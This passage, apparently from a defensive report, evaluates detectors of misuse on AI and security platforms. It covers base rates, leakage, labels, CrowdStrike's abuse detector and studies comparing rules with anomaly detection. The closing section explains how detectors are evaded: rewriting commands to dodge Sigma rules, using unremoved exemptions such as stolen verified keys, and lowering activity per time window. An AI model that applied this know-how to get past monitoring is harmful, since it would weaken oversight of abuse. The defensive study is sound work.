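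Dependence between detectors can also help. If both detectors usually flag the same misusers, requiring both to flag an account reduces recall less than it would if they were independent. A provider should therefore measure the overlap in flags among honest accounts separately from the overlap among misusers.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal wastes a lot of effort when intruders are rare, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. Waiting for a second alert adds little, though, if it comes from the same detector flagging the same legitimate habit a day later.

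### ROC and precision-recall curves

Most detectors produce a score, and the defender chooses the threshold at which a score raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more honest users. A ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, and the AUROC scores in earlier sections measure the area under it. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

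The ROC curve plots the share of misuse a detector catches against the share of harmless cases it flags, and neither share depends on how common misuse is. This makes the curve useful for comparing detectors across tests, but it can also make a poor detector look excellent. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an artificial example with 100 harmless cases for every attack. The detector finds 99 percent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, which looks nearly perfect on a ROC curve, yet it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. If attacks were 100 times rarer, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct one.

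The area under the whole ROC curve (AUROC) also includes thresholds that nobody would use. Arp and colleagues compared a neural network with a much simpler model at finding security flaws in source code. Their AUROCs were 0.984 and 0.986, so they seem equally good. But at a false-positive rate of 2.9 percent, the neural network found 82 percent of the flaws and the simpler model found 96 percent. Arp and colleagues recommend measuring the area only up to a false-positive rate that the defender could tolerate.

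Precision-recall curves show directly what share of alerts are correct, but only at the base rate in the test data. F1 also depends on the base rate because it is calculated partly from precision. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested DeepLog and four other neural networks on logs from a file system and three supercomputers. On one supercomputer's logs, DeepLog had an F1 of 0.929 even though it flagged 61 percent of the normal hours. About four-fifths of the hours in that dataset contained an anomaly, so a detector could flag almost everything and usually be right.

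Readers can check such results with Bayes' rule. Le and Zhang also varied the share of anomalies from 0.1 to 15 percent. For DeepLog on another supercomputer's logs, they report a recall of 98.7 percent, a false-positive rate of 57.6 percent and a precision of 12.4 percent at the 0.1 percent setting. That recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 0.2 percent if only 0.1 percent of test cases were anomalies. For a precision of 12.4 percent, about 8 percent of test cases would have to be anomalies, so the 0.1 percent figure may describe only the training data.

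### Analysts' time and the time to detection

A security team also needs to know how many alerts it must investigate. If each takes ten minutes, an analyst can handle 48 in an eight-hour day. The 36,000 alerts from Magnet would take one analyst about 750 working days, or ten days for each misuser found. With two independent signals, the work would take 28 days, or half a day for each misuser found.

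Ten days of work to find one person might be worthwhile if that person is trying to build a weapon, but probably not if they are reselling access. The precision a provider needs also depends on how it responds to alerts. A precision of 0.2 percent is too low for automatic bans, but a provider could still use the alerts to select accounts for review by a second, more careful model.

False-positive rates also depend on the period over which they are measured. If each day's mistakes were independent, a detector that flags 0.1 percent of honest accounts each day would flag about 3 percent of them at least once in 30 days, roughly the same share as a detector that flags 3 percent each month. On a million accounts, the daily detector would produce 1,000 alerts a day, enough to occupy 21 analysts.

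Recall is the same whether an alert comes early or late. Suppose the operator of A1 to A6 wants 162,000 answers, which takes 30 days at 5,400 a day. A detector that finds him after three days prevents 90 percent of the copying, and one that finds him after 27 days prevents 10 percent, but both have a recall of 100 percent. For bulk copying, a better measure is the share of answers he obtained before the alert. This share is less useful for a split task, because a user may gain little from most of the pieces and a great deal from the last one.

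Le and Zhang measured speed by counting how many log messages a detector examined before it raised an alert. The average can mislead if it leaves out missed cases, because a detector that catches only obvious misuse may then have a very short average delay. Testers should either include missed campaigns in the results as never detected, or report recall after one day, one week and one month.

### Requests, sessions, accounts and campaigns

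The score depends heavily on what the tester counts. Suppose three campaigns take place on the invented platform in one month:

- The copying operator uses six accounts for 30 days, with one session per account each day and 162,000 requests in total.
- B1's owner gathers the pieces of a harmful project in four sessions of ten requests each.
- A thief uses a small firm's key for 20 days, with one session and 200 requests a day.

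One detector flags A1 to A5 and nothing else. Another flags B1 and the stolen key but misses the copying operator. Their recall is as follows:

| What the tester counts | Total misuse | Detector that flags A1–A5 | Detector that flags B1 and the stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 166,040 | 81% | 2% |
| Sessions | 204 | 74% | 12% |
| Accounts | 8 | 63% | 25% |
| Campaigns | 3 | 33% | 67% |

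The detector of bulk copying looks far better when requests are counted, but worse when campaigns are. The unit counted also changes the false alarm rate. For example, 100 false alarms in a month would be 1 percent of the platform's 10,000 accounts but less than 0.001 percent of its roughly 12 million requests.

Counting campaigns suits defenders best because they aim to stop whole operations. But the tester must decide how much of a campaign a detector has to find. If one account is enough, even random guessing can look good. A program that flagged 1 percent of accounts at random would almost certainly flag at least one account in a campaign of 3,500, and would have a 6 percent chance of doing so in a campaign of six. A stricter test would require the detector to find, say, half of a campaign's accounts or to show that several of them belong together.

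Studies of other kinds of logs can count different units even when they use the same data. BGL is a public dataset of supercomputer logs, with each message labeled normal or abnormal. *LogSemFuse* (2026) groups the messages by the part of the machine that produced them, while *ContraLog* (2026) groups them into 60-second periods. Both count a group as abnormal if it contains any abnormal message.

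Le and Zhang report that DeepLog's F1 on BGL was 0.227 when messages were grouped in sets of 20, 0.426 when they were grouped by hour, and 0.998 when they were grouped by part of the machine. Grouping doesn't fully explain the last figure, because for that test they appear to have divided the data at random instead of by time, and about 45 percent of the groups contained an anomaly.

Labels for larger units may also mix harmless and malicious actions. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) examined detectors that map how programs on a computer affect one another. The labels it used classify whole programs, so a program that an attacker took over counts as malicious even while it does its normal work. The labels also cover the steps of the successful attack but can leave out failed attempts and the attacker's exploration of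 the network. On an AI platform, labeling whole accounts would likewise count B1's harmless second session as misuse.

### Misuse that nobody found

A provider can estimate precision by investigating a sample of alerts. Estimating recall is harder because the provider has to know how much misuse the detector missed, and nobody has labelled those cases.

Checking a random sample of unflagged accounts is rarely practical. In the example with a million accounts, Magnet leaves 25 misusers among about 964,000 unflagged accounts. An analyst who investigated 1,000 of these at random would have less than a 3 percent chance of finding even one misuser. Sampling more heavily from accounts that scored just below the threshold would help, but it wouldn't find misuse that the detector scored as completely normal.

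Most published recall figures therefore cover only misuse that someone already knew about, and they depend on where the labels came from. Past alerts are the easiest labels to get, but using them favours detectors that resemble the old one. Suppose a platform has 100 misusers and its old detector found 60. A new detector finds 50 of those and 20 others. Its true recall is 70 percent, but if the labels come from the old alerts, its measured recall is 83 percent and the 20 others count as false alarms.

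Red-team exercises, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission, avoid part of this problem because the attackers can record everything they did, so the tester knows what the detector missed. However, red teams try only the attacks they can think of, usually over a short period and with few accounts, and they don't have to make money from the results. A detector's recall in an exercise may therefore be a poor predictor of its recall against a patient operator who uses methods the red team didn't think of.

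Manual investigations usually provide the most reliable labels for individual cases. But investigators tend to start from an alert, a complaint or a tip, so they find large and careless campaigns more often than small and careful ones. Investigations also take time. Arp and colleagues suggest waiting until labels are stable before using them, and warn against removing uncertain cases from the test data. Removing them makes the test easier, because cases that confuse an investigator often confuse a detector too.

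Some researchers now have language models assign the labels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) lists this among nine common pitfalls in security research on language models, because the labels can look right but contain subtle errors. The Magnet study may contain such errors. Isak and Dressman had GPT-4.1 grade each phishing attempt against eight items. One item awards a point if the login page has no "demo" marking, and another does the same for the email. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced a login page or an email in these runs, but the grader gave it each of those points 21.7 percent of the time. An attempt needed four points to count as an attack, so two unearned points could have changed some labels.

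The cutoff also affects which flags count as false alarms. An attempt with three points counted as a failed attack, and the study included failed attacks among its harmless scenarios. If Magnet flagged such an attempt, the study would count a false alarm, even though a provider might well want to know that someone had obtained part of a phishing kit.

### Estimating misses from two detectors

A provider with two detectors can use the overlap between the misuse each one finds to estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

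Suppose one detector finds 60 misusers, another finds 40, and 24 appear on both lists. The first detector found 24 of the second's 40, or 60 percent. If the detectors work independently, that is an estimate of the first detector's recall among all misusers, which suggests a total of 100:

```
estimated total = (found by detector 1 × found by detector 2)
                  / found by both

                = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100
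```

The detectors found 76 different misusers between them, so about 24 remain undetected. The provider has to confirm the cases before making this estimate, since shared false alarms would distort it. The provider also needs a reasonably large overlap between the detectors' findings, because if they had only two people in common, one more or one fewer would change the estimate greatly.

Independence is again the main difficulty. Suppose 50 misusers are careless and 50 are careful, and each detector finds 90 percent of the careless ones and 10 percent of the careful ones. Each then finds 50 people, and about 41 appear on both lists. The formula estimates about 61 misusers instead of 100, so the provider would think each detector had 82 percent recall when it actually had 50 percent. Two very different detectors, such as one based on timing and one based on content, should give a better estimate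 than two versions of the same method, but both may still miss careful misusers.

### Test data that leaks into training

A detector's score means little if its developers used the test data to build it. Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten kinds of mistake and found at least three in every paper. In 73 percent of the papers, the detector benefited at least somewhat from information it wouldn't have in practice. The papers discussed only 22 percent of the mistakes.

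Evertz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that review, later examined 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls they contained. The two reviews used different lists of pitfalls, so comparing them can't show whether research has improved. In one of Evertz and colleagues' experiments, adding 20 percent of the test data to a model's training data raised its F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11.

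Leakage can happen without anyone training on the test data. *Which Leakage Types Matter* (2026) measured several kinds on 2,047 datasets from many fields. Choosing the model version that does best on the test data raised the AUROC by 0.040 on average. Training repeatedly from different random starting values and reporting the best run raised it by 0.045. These gains can exceed the real differences between detectors. On HDFS, a popular dataset from a file system, *LogCDM* (2026) found that the F1 scores of the strongest small models were within 0.005 of one another.

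Dividing data at random causes another kind of leakage, because the detector can learn from events that happened after the ones it is tested on. Le and Zhang's DeepLog model had an F1 of 0.927 when they trained it on a random selection of BGL's hour-long periods, but only 0.426 when they trained it on the earlier logs and tested it on the later ones. Its recall rose, but it flagged more than half of the normal periods because it treated every new type of message as an anomaly.

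New message types are common in that dataset. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) used the first 70 percent of BGL's time periods for training and found that 1,222 of the 2,746 message types first appeared in the rest. An AI provider that keeps adding models and tools would face much the same problem.

Some detectors' scores fall less. In Le and Zhang's test, the score of LogRobust, a neural network that learns from labelled examples and uses the meaning of messages, fell only from 0.981 to 0.967. *LogCDM* reports a drop of 0.095 for its own method on BGL and 0.054 on HDFS. The HDFS figure needs some caution because, according to *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, the published HDFS sessions have no reliable time order.

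All accounts from one coordinated campaign should be in the same part of the data, either training or test. If A1 to A3 are in the training data and A4 to A6 are in the test data, the detector may simply recognise the operator's prompts from training. Testers can group accounts this way only for campaigns they have already identified, so an undiscovered campaign could still have accounts in both parts.

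Recent work has begun to address these problems. *Towards Understanding LLM-Based Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains on earlier logs and tests only on later ones. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) proposes that researchers testing intrusion detectors state what they count and which labels they use, choose the alert threshold without looking at the attacks in the test data, and publish the score for each case so that others can recalculate the results. It also notes that results from a detector trained on the days after an attack can't show that the detector would have caught the attack at the time.

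### Artificial logs

Even a careful test can give a misleading result if the logs are unrealistic. Axelsson raised this concern about a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, that tested intrusion detectors on simulated network traffic. He suspected that the attacks changed between training and testing while the ordinary traffic did not. A detector that treated only a very narrow range of traffic as normal would then score well, but it might raise many more false alarms on a real network.

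Arp and colleagues used a later dataset to compare a detector called Kitsune with a simpler method. Kitsune's creators had recorded the dataset, which contains two hours of traffic from three computers and nine other devices, such as internet-connected appliances, during a simulated infection with the Mirai malware. Kitsune extracts 115 measurements from each packet and passes them through several neural networks. The simpler method only counted packets in ten-second periods and flagged unusually high or low counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, Kitsune detected 88.2 percent of the malicious packets and the counting method detected 99.6 percent.

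The attack was easy to find because it caused a large jump in traffic. All harmless activity also seemed to stop when the attack began, which would be very unusual on a real network. Success on this dataset is therefore poor evidence for a complex detector, though the result doesn't mean that counting packets is a good defence against Mirai.

Differences between data sources can have a similar effect. In another experiment, Arp and colleagues took harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. A well-known malware detector found 96.4 percent of the malicious apps, but only 84.6 percent when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. One of the features it relied on most was the web address of Google's store, so it had partly learned to recognize where an app came from. A test of AI logs could have the same flaw if the harmless conversations come from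 real users but a program generates all the attacks.

The most common public log datasets have further problems. According to *AnomalyGen* (2025), the creators of the HDFS dataset introduced planned faults into a normally working system. Those anomalies are technical failures, so detecting them doesn't show that a detector can find a person who is trying to hide. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (2024) analysed six public datasets and found that most of the anomalies have little to do with the order of events. Simple methods could detect a large share of them, which weakens the case for sequence models such as DeepLog that researchers have tested on this data.

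Better data is hard to get. *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) says that Loghub, the main public collection of logs, has little from modern cloud systems or newer kinds of attack, and that companies rarely share their logs because the logs contain sensitive personal and professional information. Conversations with an AI model can be at least as sensitive.

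## Rules and anomaly detection compared on the same platform

Nobody appears to have published a side-by-side test of rules and anomaly detection on an AI provider's own logs. The closest comparison comes from CrowdStrike, whose customers use its Falcon platform to protect their computers. Falcon is not an AI service, but the people who misuse it often work from real accounts and use functions that honest customers also use, as a thief with a stolen API key does on an AI service. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar et al., 2026) describes how the company built a new detector for this misuse and compared it with its existing rules.

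### How CrowdStrike's detector works

An intruder might trick a customer's employee into giving up a login, then use it to enter Falcon and switch off the alarms that would reveal the intrusion. Others use the platform to learn which attacks it misses. CrowdStrike already had rules to detect such abuse, including one that fires when someone connects from a non-standard browser. Drew and colleagues say that these rules raised too many false alarms, caught little real abuse and often used only one source of data.

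The new detector uses five sources. It starts with "interesting events", which are actions that could help an intruder, such as dismissing an alarm or creating a new user, and ignores all other actions. It then adds details of the browser and device, the network address, the customer (such as its number of employees) and any security tickets that overlap with the event. A ticket can show that investigators are already looking into the user.

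The browser data gives each user a baseline. For each attribute, such as the type of browser, the detector estimates how likely user u is to have the value x:

```
P(x | u) = (N(x, u) + α) / (N(u) + 1)

α = number of new values for the user / number of events
```

N(u) is the user's number of recorded events, and N(x, u) is the number of those with the value x. The α term smooths the estimate so that a value new to the user doesn't get a probability of zero. Suppose a user has 99 events, all in Chrome. If α is calculated from only this user's events, it is 1/99, because Chrome was new only in the first event. Chrome then scores 0.99 and Firefox about 0.0001. For a user with a single event, α is 1 and an unfamiliar browser scores 0.5, so a short history doesn't make someone look suspicious.

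An isolation forest then gives each event an anomaly score, and the detector drops the events that look normal, which later steps can't recover. On past data, CrowdStrike could keep all the known abuse by passing on the most unusual 20 percent of events, but passing on the most unusual 2.5 percent kept only about 40 percent of it.

Drew and colleagues found that anomaly scores alone struggle to separate abuse from harmless oddities, such as a company's rare but legitimate VPN (a service that routes traffic through another network). They therefore asked investigators to rank risk factors from "extremely bad" to "somewhat good". A link to a known attacker is extremely bad, for example, and a suspicious VPN is very bad. Each data source gets a risk score between 0 and 1:

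```
risk = base + worst grade present + smaller additions for lower grades
       - good factors

contribution of a grade = weight × (1 - e^(-a × number of factors))
```

If a is 1, one factor contributes 63 percent of its grade's weight, two together contribute 86 percent, and three 95 percent, so each additional factor adds less than the one before.

The detector takes a weighted sum of the five risk scores and the anomaly score, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and divides it by 1 + w × (1 − anomaly score). If w is 1, it divides by 1.1 for an event with an anomaly score of 0.9 and by 1.8 for one with a score of 0.2, so the same rescaled sum gives the more unusual event a final score over 60 percent higher. Investigators receive the events with the highest final scores, along with the risk factors present and the ten features that contributed most to the anomaly score.

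### Two tests against the existing rules

CrowdStrike first ran the detector on three months of past data containing 28 known cases of abuse. It then used the detector on live data for five months, alongside the rules:

| | New detector | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on 28 past cases | 39% | 4% |
| Live alerts that investigators reviewed | 173 | 1,925 |
| Real abuse among those alerts | 23 | 71 |
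| Precision in live use | 13.3% | 3.7% |

The recall figures correspond to 11 cases for the new detector and one for the rules. Drew and colleagues describe the difference as a 35 percent increase in coverage, but it is 35 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 56 points. The new detector also sent 30 percent fewer alerts on the past data, partly because the team had set its threshold to send fewer than the rules did.

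The historical test probably overstates the new detector's performance. Because so few cases were known, the team tuned the score's weights on the same data they used for the test, and they acknowledge that this may have leaked information. Security tickets were also both an input to the detector and a source for some of the 28 labels. If a ticket was already open when the detector scored an event, it could have hinted at the event's label.

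The rules' results are also hard to reconcile, because they found one case in three months of past data but 71 in five months of live use. Several of the 71 alerts may have come from the same incident, or the historical collection may contain mostly cases that the rules were bad at finding. The historical baseline also included only rule alerts rated high or critical, so a case that raised a lower-rated alert would count as a miss. The recall of 4 percent is therefore a doubtful estimate of how well the rules usually work.

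### Which one found more

The live test is better evidence because the detector had not seen the data before, although the team adjusted some features and risk factors during the trial. The difference in precision is too large to be due to chance alone. Investigators reviewed about 27 alerts for each real case with the rules, and between seven and eight with the new detector. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, finding one real case takes about four and a half hours with the rules and an hour and a quarter with the new detector.

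The rules still found more abuse in total, with 71 cases to the new detector's 23. The two methods found mostly different cases, since the high and critical rules had missed 19 of the detector's 23. If all 71 rule cases came from those same rules, the two methods found 90 cases between them and shared only four. Without the rules, the platform could then have missed up to 67 cases.

But investigators reviewed very different proportions of the two sets of alerts. They reviewed 1,925 alerts from the rules, so the rules must have produced at least that many. The new detector produced 57.6 percent fewer, or at least about 816, and investigators reviewed 173 of those, at most 21 percent. If the unreviewed alerts were as good as the reviewed ones, the full set would have contained about 108 real cases, more than the rules found. But the unreviewed alerts may well have been worse if investigators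 started with the highest scores. The test therefore can't show which method would find more real cases if people reviewed every alert.

The small overlap also suggests that both methods missed a lot. The fish-counting formula gives a total of about 400 cases (23 × 71 / 4), of which investigators confirmed 90. This estimate is very rough, because one more shared case would lower it to about 330, and two methods that look for different signs may find few of the same cases even when little abuse remains hidden.

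### A combination tested against rules alone

Experts chose which events the new detector treats as interesting and ranked its risk factors, much as they would when writing rules. The detector also joins five sources of data, as correlation rules do, while the existing rules often used one. Drew and colleagues didn't test the anomaly score and the ranked factors separately. The improvement could have come from the statistics, the experts' rankings, or joining the data.

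A system built around an isolation forest had over three times the precision of a large company's rules. Some of that advantage may come from joining five data sources, since the company never tried well-written rules on the same joined data. The low overlap between the two systems probably matters more to a provider deciding what to run, because it is a good reason to keep the old rules when adding a new detector.

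An AI provider could use the baseline of browsers and devices for people who log in through a website, but it would need a different baseline for software that calls a model with an API key, because that software has no browser. The replacement could use the key's usual network addresses, models and request sizes, if the provider logs them.

### Staged logins

A much smaller study compared rules with statistics more directly. Henshaw and Karmakar (2026), in *From Noise to Signal*, staged 75 login scenarios on a test network and ran two widely used products on them. Wazuh relies mainly on written rules, while OpenSearch's detector uses statistical anomaly detection. The team also had language models classify the scenarios. The published percentages imply that 51 scenarios were anomalous and 24 normal:

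| Detector | Anomalous scenarios caught (of 51) | False alarms (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Wazuh (rules) | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch (statistics) | 13 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language model) | 45 | 2 |

The difference between Wazuh and OpenSearch is too small to mean much, and both missed most of the anomalies. They did even worse on 20 borderline scenarios, where Wazuh caught four and OpenSearch caught three, while Llama, a small model from 2024, caught 16.

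However, Henshaw and Karmakar helped Llama considerably by giving it a description of the behaviour, seven cues to consider and the severity scale that they used for the correct answers. Llama also raised false alarms in two of the 24 normal scenarios, or about 8 percent, which would be far too many on a platform where misuse is rare. Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave a usable answer for only five of the 20 borderline scenarios. The study is some evidence that a language model could help to judge a case once another detector has gathered the facts, but not that it could replace the rules.

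### Complex and simple detectors of intrusions

A provider that adds anomaly detection also has to decide how complex to make the detector. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly on host activity records, which show how the programs, files and network connections on a computer affect one another. Many recent detectors turn these records into a graph and use a large neural network to learn what normal activity looks like.

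Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sometimes Simpler is Better*, re-implemented eight such systems and found that their own small neural network, Velox, matched or beat them on five of seven datasets from DARPA exercises. Velox reads the names of two connected items, such as a program and a file, predicts what kind of action links them, and treats a poor prediction as an anomaly. Bilot and Pasquier (2025), in *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that Velox needs much less time and memory than the larger systems, which makes it easier to run as events arrive. They also doubt that the DARPA data is realistic, because its harmless activity is partly artificial and its attacks are unusually conspicuous.

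An even simpler method did well in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*. It is an allowlist that flags any program whose name or path didn't appear in the training data. The study compared it with four learned detectors, including Velox, on four DARPA datasets:

| Dataset | Descriptive fields filled in | Allowlist, F1 | Best learned detector, F1 |
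|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 24% | 0.021 | 0.007 |
| FiveDirections | 42% | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Trace | 53% | 0.107 | 0.008 |
| Theia | 87% | 0.273 | 0.251 |

The allowlist had the highest F1 on every dataset but was still a poor detector on most of them. Its precision on FiveDirections was 0.3 percent. The learned detectors' scores also depend on their thresholds. On Theia, lowering the threshold of the best learned detector, Theseus, to 60 percent of its original value raised its F1 to 0.623, with a false-positive rate about an eighth of the allowlist's. The researchers found this threshold by trying several on the test data, so the result shows what Theseus could achieve, and a defender who had to choose a threshold in advance might have done worse.

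Of the four datasets, Theia also has the most complete descriptions of programs and files. This fits the idea that richer logs favour complex detectors, but four datasets are too few to prove it.

Some published scores for the complex systems are also misleading. *Where the Numbers Come From* examined 994 alarms from one of them, ThreaTrace. Only seven were on items labelled as part of an attack, a precision of 0.7 percent. The published scoring method gave a precision of 93.8 percent because it also counted labelled items within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignored false alarms within two steps of a labelled item.

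The same audit found an error in Velox's released code, which gave the network information about how many connections each item had, although it was supposed to use only descriptions of the items. In controlled tests on two computers' records, correcting the error worsened the results of a version of Velox that used only each item's type. The effect on the version that reads names varied by computer. A small network may still compete with large ones, but names alone may not explain its success.

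Results on company data have been worse. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested five learned detectors on records from customers of two commercial security services. Their average AUROC was 0.61 on a real attack that used a victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency and 0.57 on a real theft of information, not much better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. On machines where normal activity kept changing, three of the five had false-positive rates above 23 percent even when there was no attack. The team's remedy reduced the rate from about 25 to 10 percent, which is still very high.

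This shows that learned detectors can do badly on attacks that rules can find. It doesn't show that rules would have done better overall, because Xiao and colleagues chose the real attacks by investigating alerts from their own rule-based system. The rules had therefore caught some sign of each attack before the test began.

### Complex and simple detectors on software logs

Results on ordinary software logs are similarly mixed. In *Fast Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods on Software Logs*, Nyyssölä, Mäntylä and Wang (2026) ran four fast detectors on seven datasets. One was an isolation forest, and the simplest counted words that had not appeared in training. Performance depended most on the dataset, with average F1 ranging from 0.276 on the hardest to 0.884 on the easiest, even though the team used the correct labels to find a good threshold for each test. They concluded that they could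 not recommend any one method for all logs, but they advised against the isolation forest when speed matters.

Removing known anomalies from the training data raised average F1 from 0.557 to 0.653. This would be difficult for an AI provider, since it can't remove misuse it hasn't found. Nyyssölä and colleagues also found that splitting the data at random instead of by time didn't inflate the scores of these four detectors, though it did for a detector trained on labelled examples. The warning about random splits may therefore matter less for simple unsupervised methods.

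Doubts about complex log detectors go back at least to Le and Zhang in 2022. *AnomalyGen* summarises an older comparison on five public datasets in which simple algorithms were faster and more accurate.

Newer models don't necessarily do better. In *TriCalRAG* (2026), DeepLog, an older neural network, had an F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.644 and 0.560 for two language models. But half of the test cases were anomalies, so a detector that flagged every case would have scored 0.667. The language models' scores were macro-averages. If they were averaged over the anomalous and normal classes, as is common, DeepLog's equivalent score would be about 0.60, between the two language models. DeepLog was also tested on only 120 cases, compared with 600 for each run of the language models.

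The best evidence for complex models concerns events that are unusual only in context, such as an ordinary message at the wrong point in a sequence. In *A layered architecture for log analysis in complex IT systems* (2025), only two neural networks, one of them DeepLog, found such anomalies reliably. An isolation forest and two other simple methods missed most of them. The test covered only anomalies that clearly belonged to one type, so it may exaggerate the difference. The result is still a reason to try sequence models on AI agents' tool calls, although the order of calls mattered little in Zavrak's tests.

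## How each kind of detector is evaded

In most of the tests described so far, nobody adjusted the attack to get past the detector. Real operators have reason to, since a ban means losing accounts and time. Every detector relies on assumptions about how misuse will look in the logs, and operators can evade it by making one of those assumptions false. This often takes more time or money, or reduces their volume, and it may leave a different trace that defenders can look for.

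### The same act in different words

Many rules search for particular text, such as a program's name followed by a certain option. Such a rule works only if the attacker's wording is roughly what the rule's author expected. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewritten commands could evade Sigma rules, which companies use to protect their own networks. They took the 292 rules in SigmaHQ's February 2021 collection that examined newly started Windows programs, about two-fifths of the total. For each rule, they tried to carry out the malicious act on a test machine and confirm that the rule fired. They then looked for another way to write the command that had the same effect but matched no Sigma rule.

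The team fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded 19 others, a total of 129, or 44 percent. Another 51 might also be open to evasion, but the team lacked the software or the time to confirm it. Twelve rules were broken and didn't detect what they were meant to. The team found no evasion for the remaining 100. All the successful changes were of five simple kinds: adding characters that the program ignores, swapping in equivalents, leaving out unnecessary parts, changing the order, and writing a value in another notation.

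Such changes take an attacker almost no effort. However, the altered command is still in the log, and Uetz and colleagues say that an analyst who reads it can often recognise the evasion quickly.

These rules were for company computers, and each tested a single event. The result casts serious doubt on rules that search prompts or tool calls for certain words, since users can rephrase a prompt even more freely than a command. It applies less to rules that link accounts, for example by a shared payment card, because an operator has to obtain another card to evade them.

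### Learning from the rules

Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES to catch evasions. It runs alongside the rules and uses a classifier trained to distinguish the rules' search terms from the commands in an organisation's ordinary logs. If a new command resembles the search terms more than the ordinary commands, AMIDES raises an alert and lists the ten rules that the attacker most likely evaded. The organisation doesn't need recorded attacks to train the classifier, because the rules serve as the examples of misuse.

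The team trained AMIDES on two weeks of logs from an organisation with more than 50,000 users and tested it on the next two weeks. It caught 358 of the 512 evasions the team had written, or 70 percent, with no false alarms on about 74 million harmless events. For 95 percent of the evasions it caught, the list included the rule that had been evaded.

The absence of false alarms may not carry over to other networks. The harmless events came from machines that ran a remote-controlled browser and related programs, and only 266 different program names appeared in four weeks. The result also depended heavily on the alert threshold. A lower threshold would have caught 26 more evasions, for a total of 75 percent, but it would also have raised roughly 3,500 false alarms, and only about one alert in ten would have been real.

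Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues (2026), in *Catch Me If You Can*, generated commands that achieve the same effect by different means. The leading evasion detector caught only 22.7 percent of them, compared with 69.9 percent of an older set of evasions.

### Testing what the misuse requires

A rule is harder to evade if it tests for something the attacker needs. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes Encore, a system that builds such rules, mostly for attacks on web servers. Encore analyses published code that exploits a known security flaw, identifies which requests the code sends and what the code does on the server, and turns these into rules.

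When attacks on ten flaws were each rewritten in 11 ways to test evasion, Encore caught 105 of the 110 variants. The test somewhat favoured Encore, because the rewriting never changed which page or file the attacker requested, and many of Encore's rules check for that.

This approach can also cause false alarms. In one test, the Encore rules that checked only the request flagged 6,219 of 23,512 legitimate requests, because honest visitors may need the same page as the attacker. Rules that also checked the request's content or its effect on the server flagged none of them, but they detected attacks on only 12 of the 45 flaws in the study, compared with 43 for all the rules together. ProvG, an older system in the comparison, reduces details to such broad categories that the rewriting had no effect on it, but it found only five of the ten original attacks and often matched activity to the wrong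 flaw.

An AI platform would have the same problem, because a rule about combined volume is hard for a bulk copier to avoid but also catches large honest customers.

Defenders could instead write rules for likely variations in advance. *Automated Rule Mutation for Emerging Attack Variants using Infrastructure-Aware Technique Proximity* (2026) proposes a system that starts from an existing rule, identifies other techniques that would suit the organisation's network, and uses language models to help write rules for them. Uetz and colleagues warn that automatically generating similar rules may produce too many false alarms unless someone tunes the rules to the network. Encore's developers found some support for this concern when they asked Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to write rules from the same exploit code. The models' rules detected attacks on 32 and 31 of the 45 flaws, but they also fired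 on the logs of the wrong flaw in 37 and 31 of 1,964 pairings, compared with five for Encore.

### Exemptions that nobody removes

Defenders also create gaps when they exempt harmless cases from a rule. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ's rules. Maintainers added exemptions in 1,642 revisions and removed them in only 304, and an estimated 87 percent of exemptions were still in force after three years. One likely reason is that an exemption stops the alerts that would have led someone to reconsider it.

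A program without special privileges could use 64 percent of the exemptions based on a file's name or location. The study shows that these gaps exist but not that attackers use them. Its counts come from software that classified the revisions. One author checked a sample by hand and agreed with about 83 percent of the exemptions the software had identified.

On the invented platform, the rule for linked accounts might exempt companies whose identity the provider has verified. A thief could then evade the rule by stealing such a company's key. The thief's requests might still look unusual compared with the company's history, so the provider should keep running anomaly detection on exempt accounts. It could also give each exemption an expiry date. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest that reviewers start with exemptions that are both broad and easy to satisfy, which made up 12 percent of file-based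 exemptions.

### Counts, time windows and missing logs

A rule that counts events flags an entity that does a lot within a set period. Operators can evade it by doing less in each period, but they then need more time or more accounts. If the operator of A1 to A6 halves the number of requests from each account, he must either spend 60 days instead of 30 collecting his 162,000 answers or run 12 accounts instead of six. Twelve accounts need more sign-ups and payments, and they form 66 pairs instead of 15, any of which might share a detail that links them.

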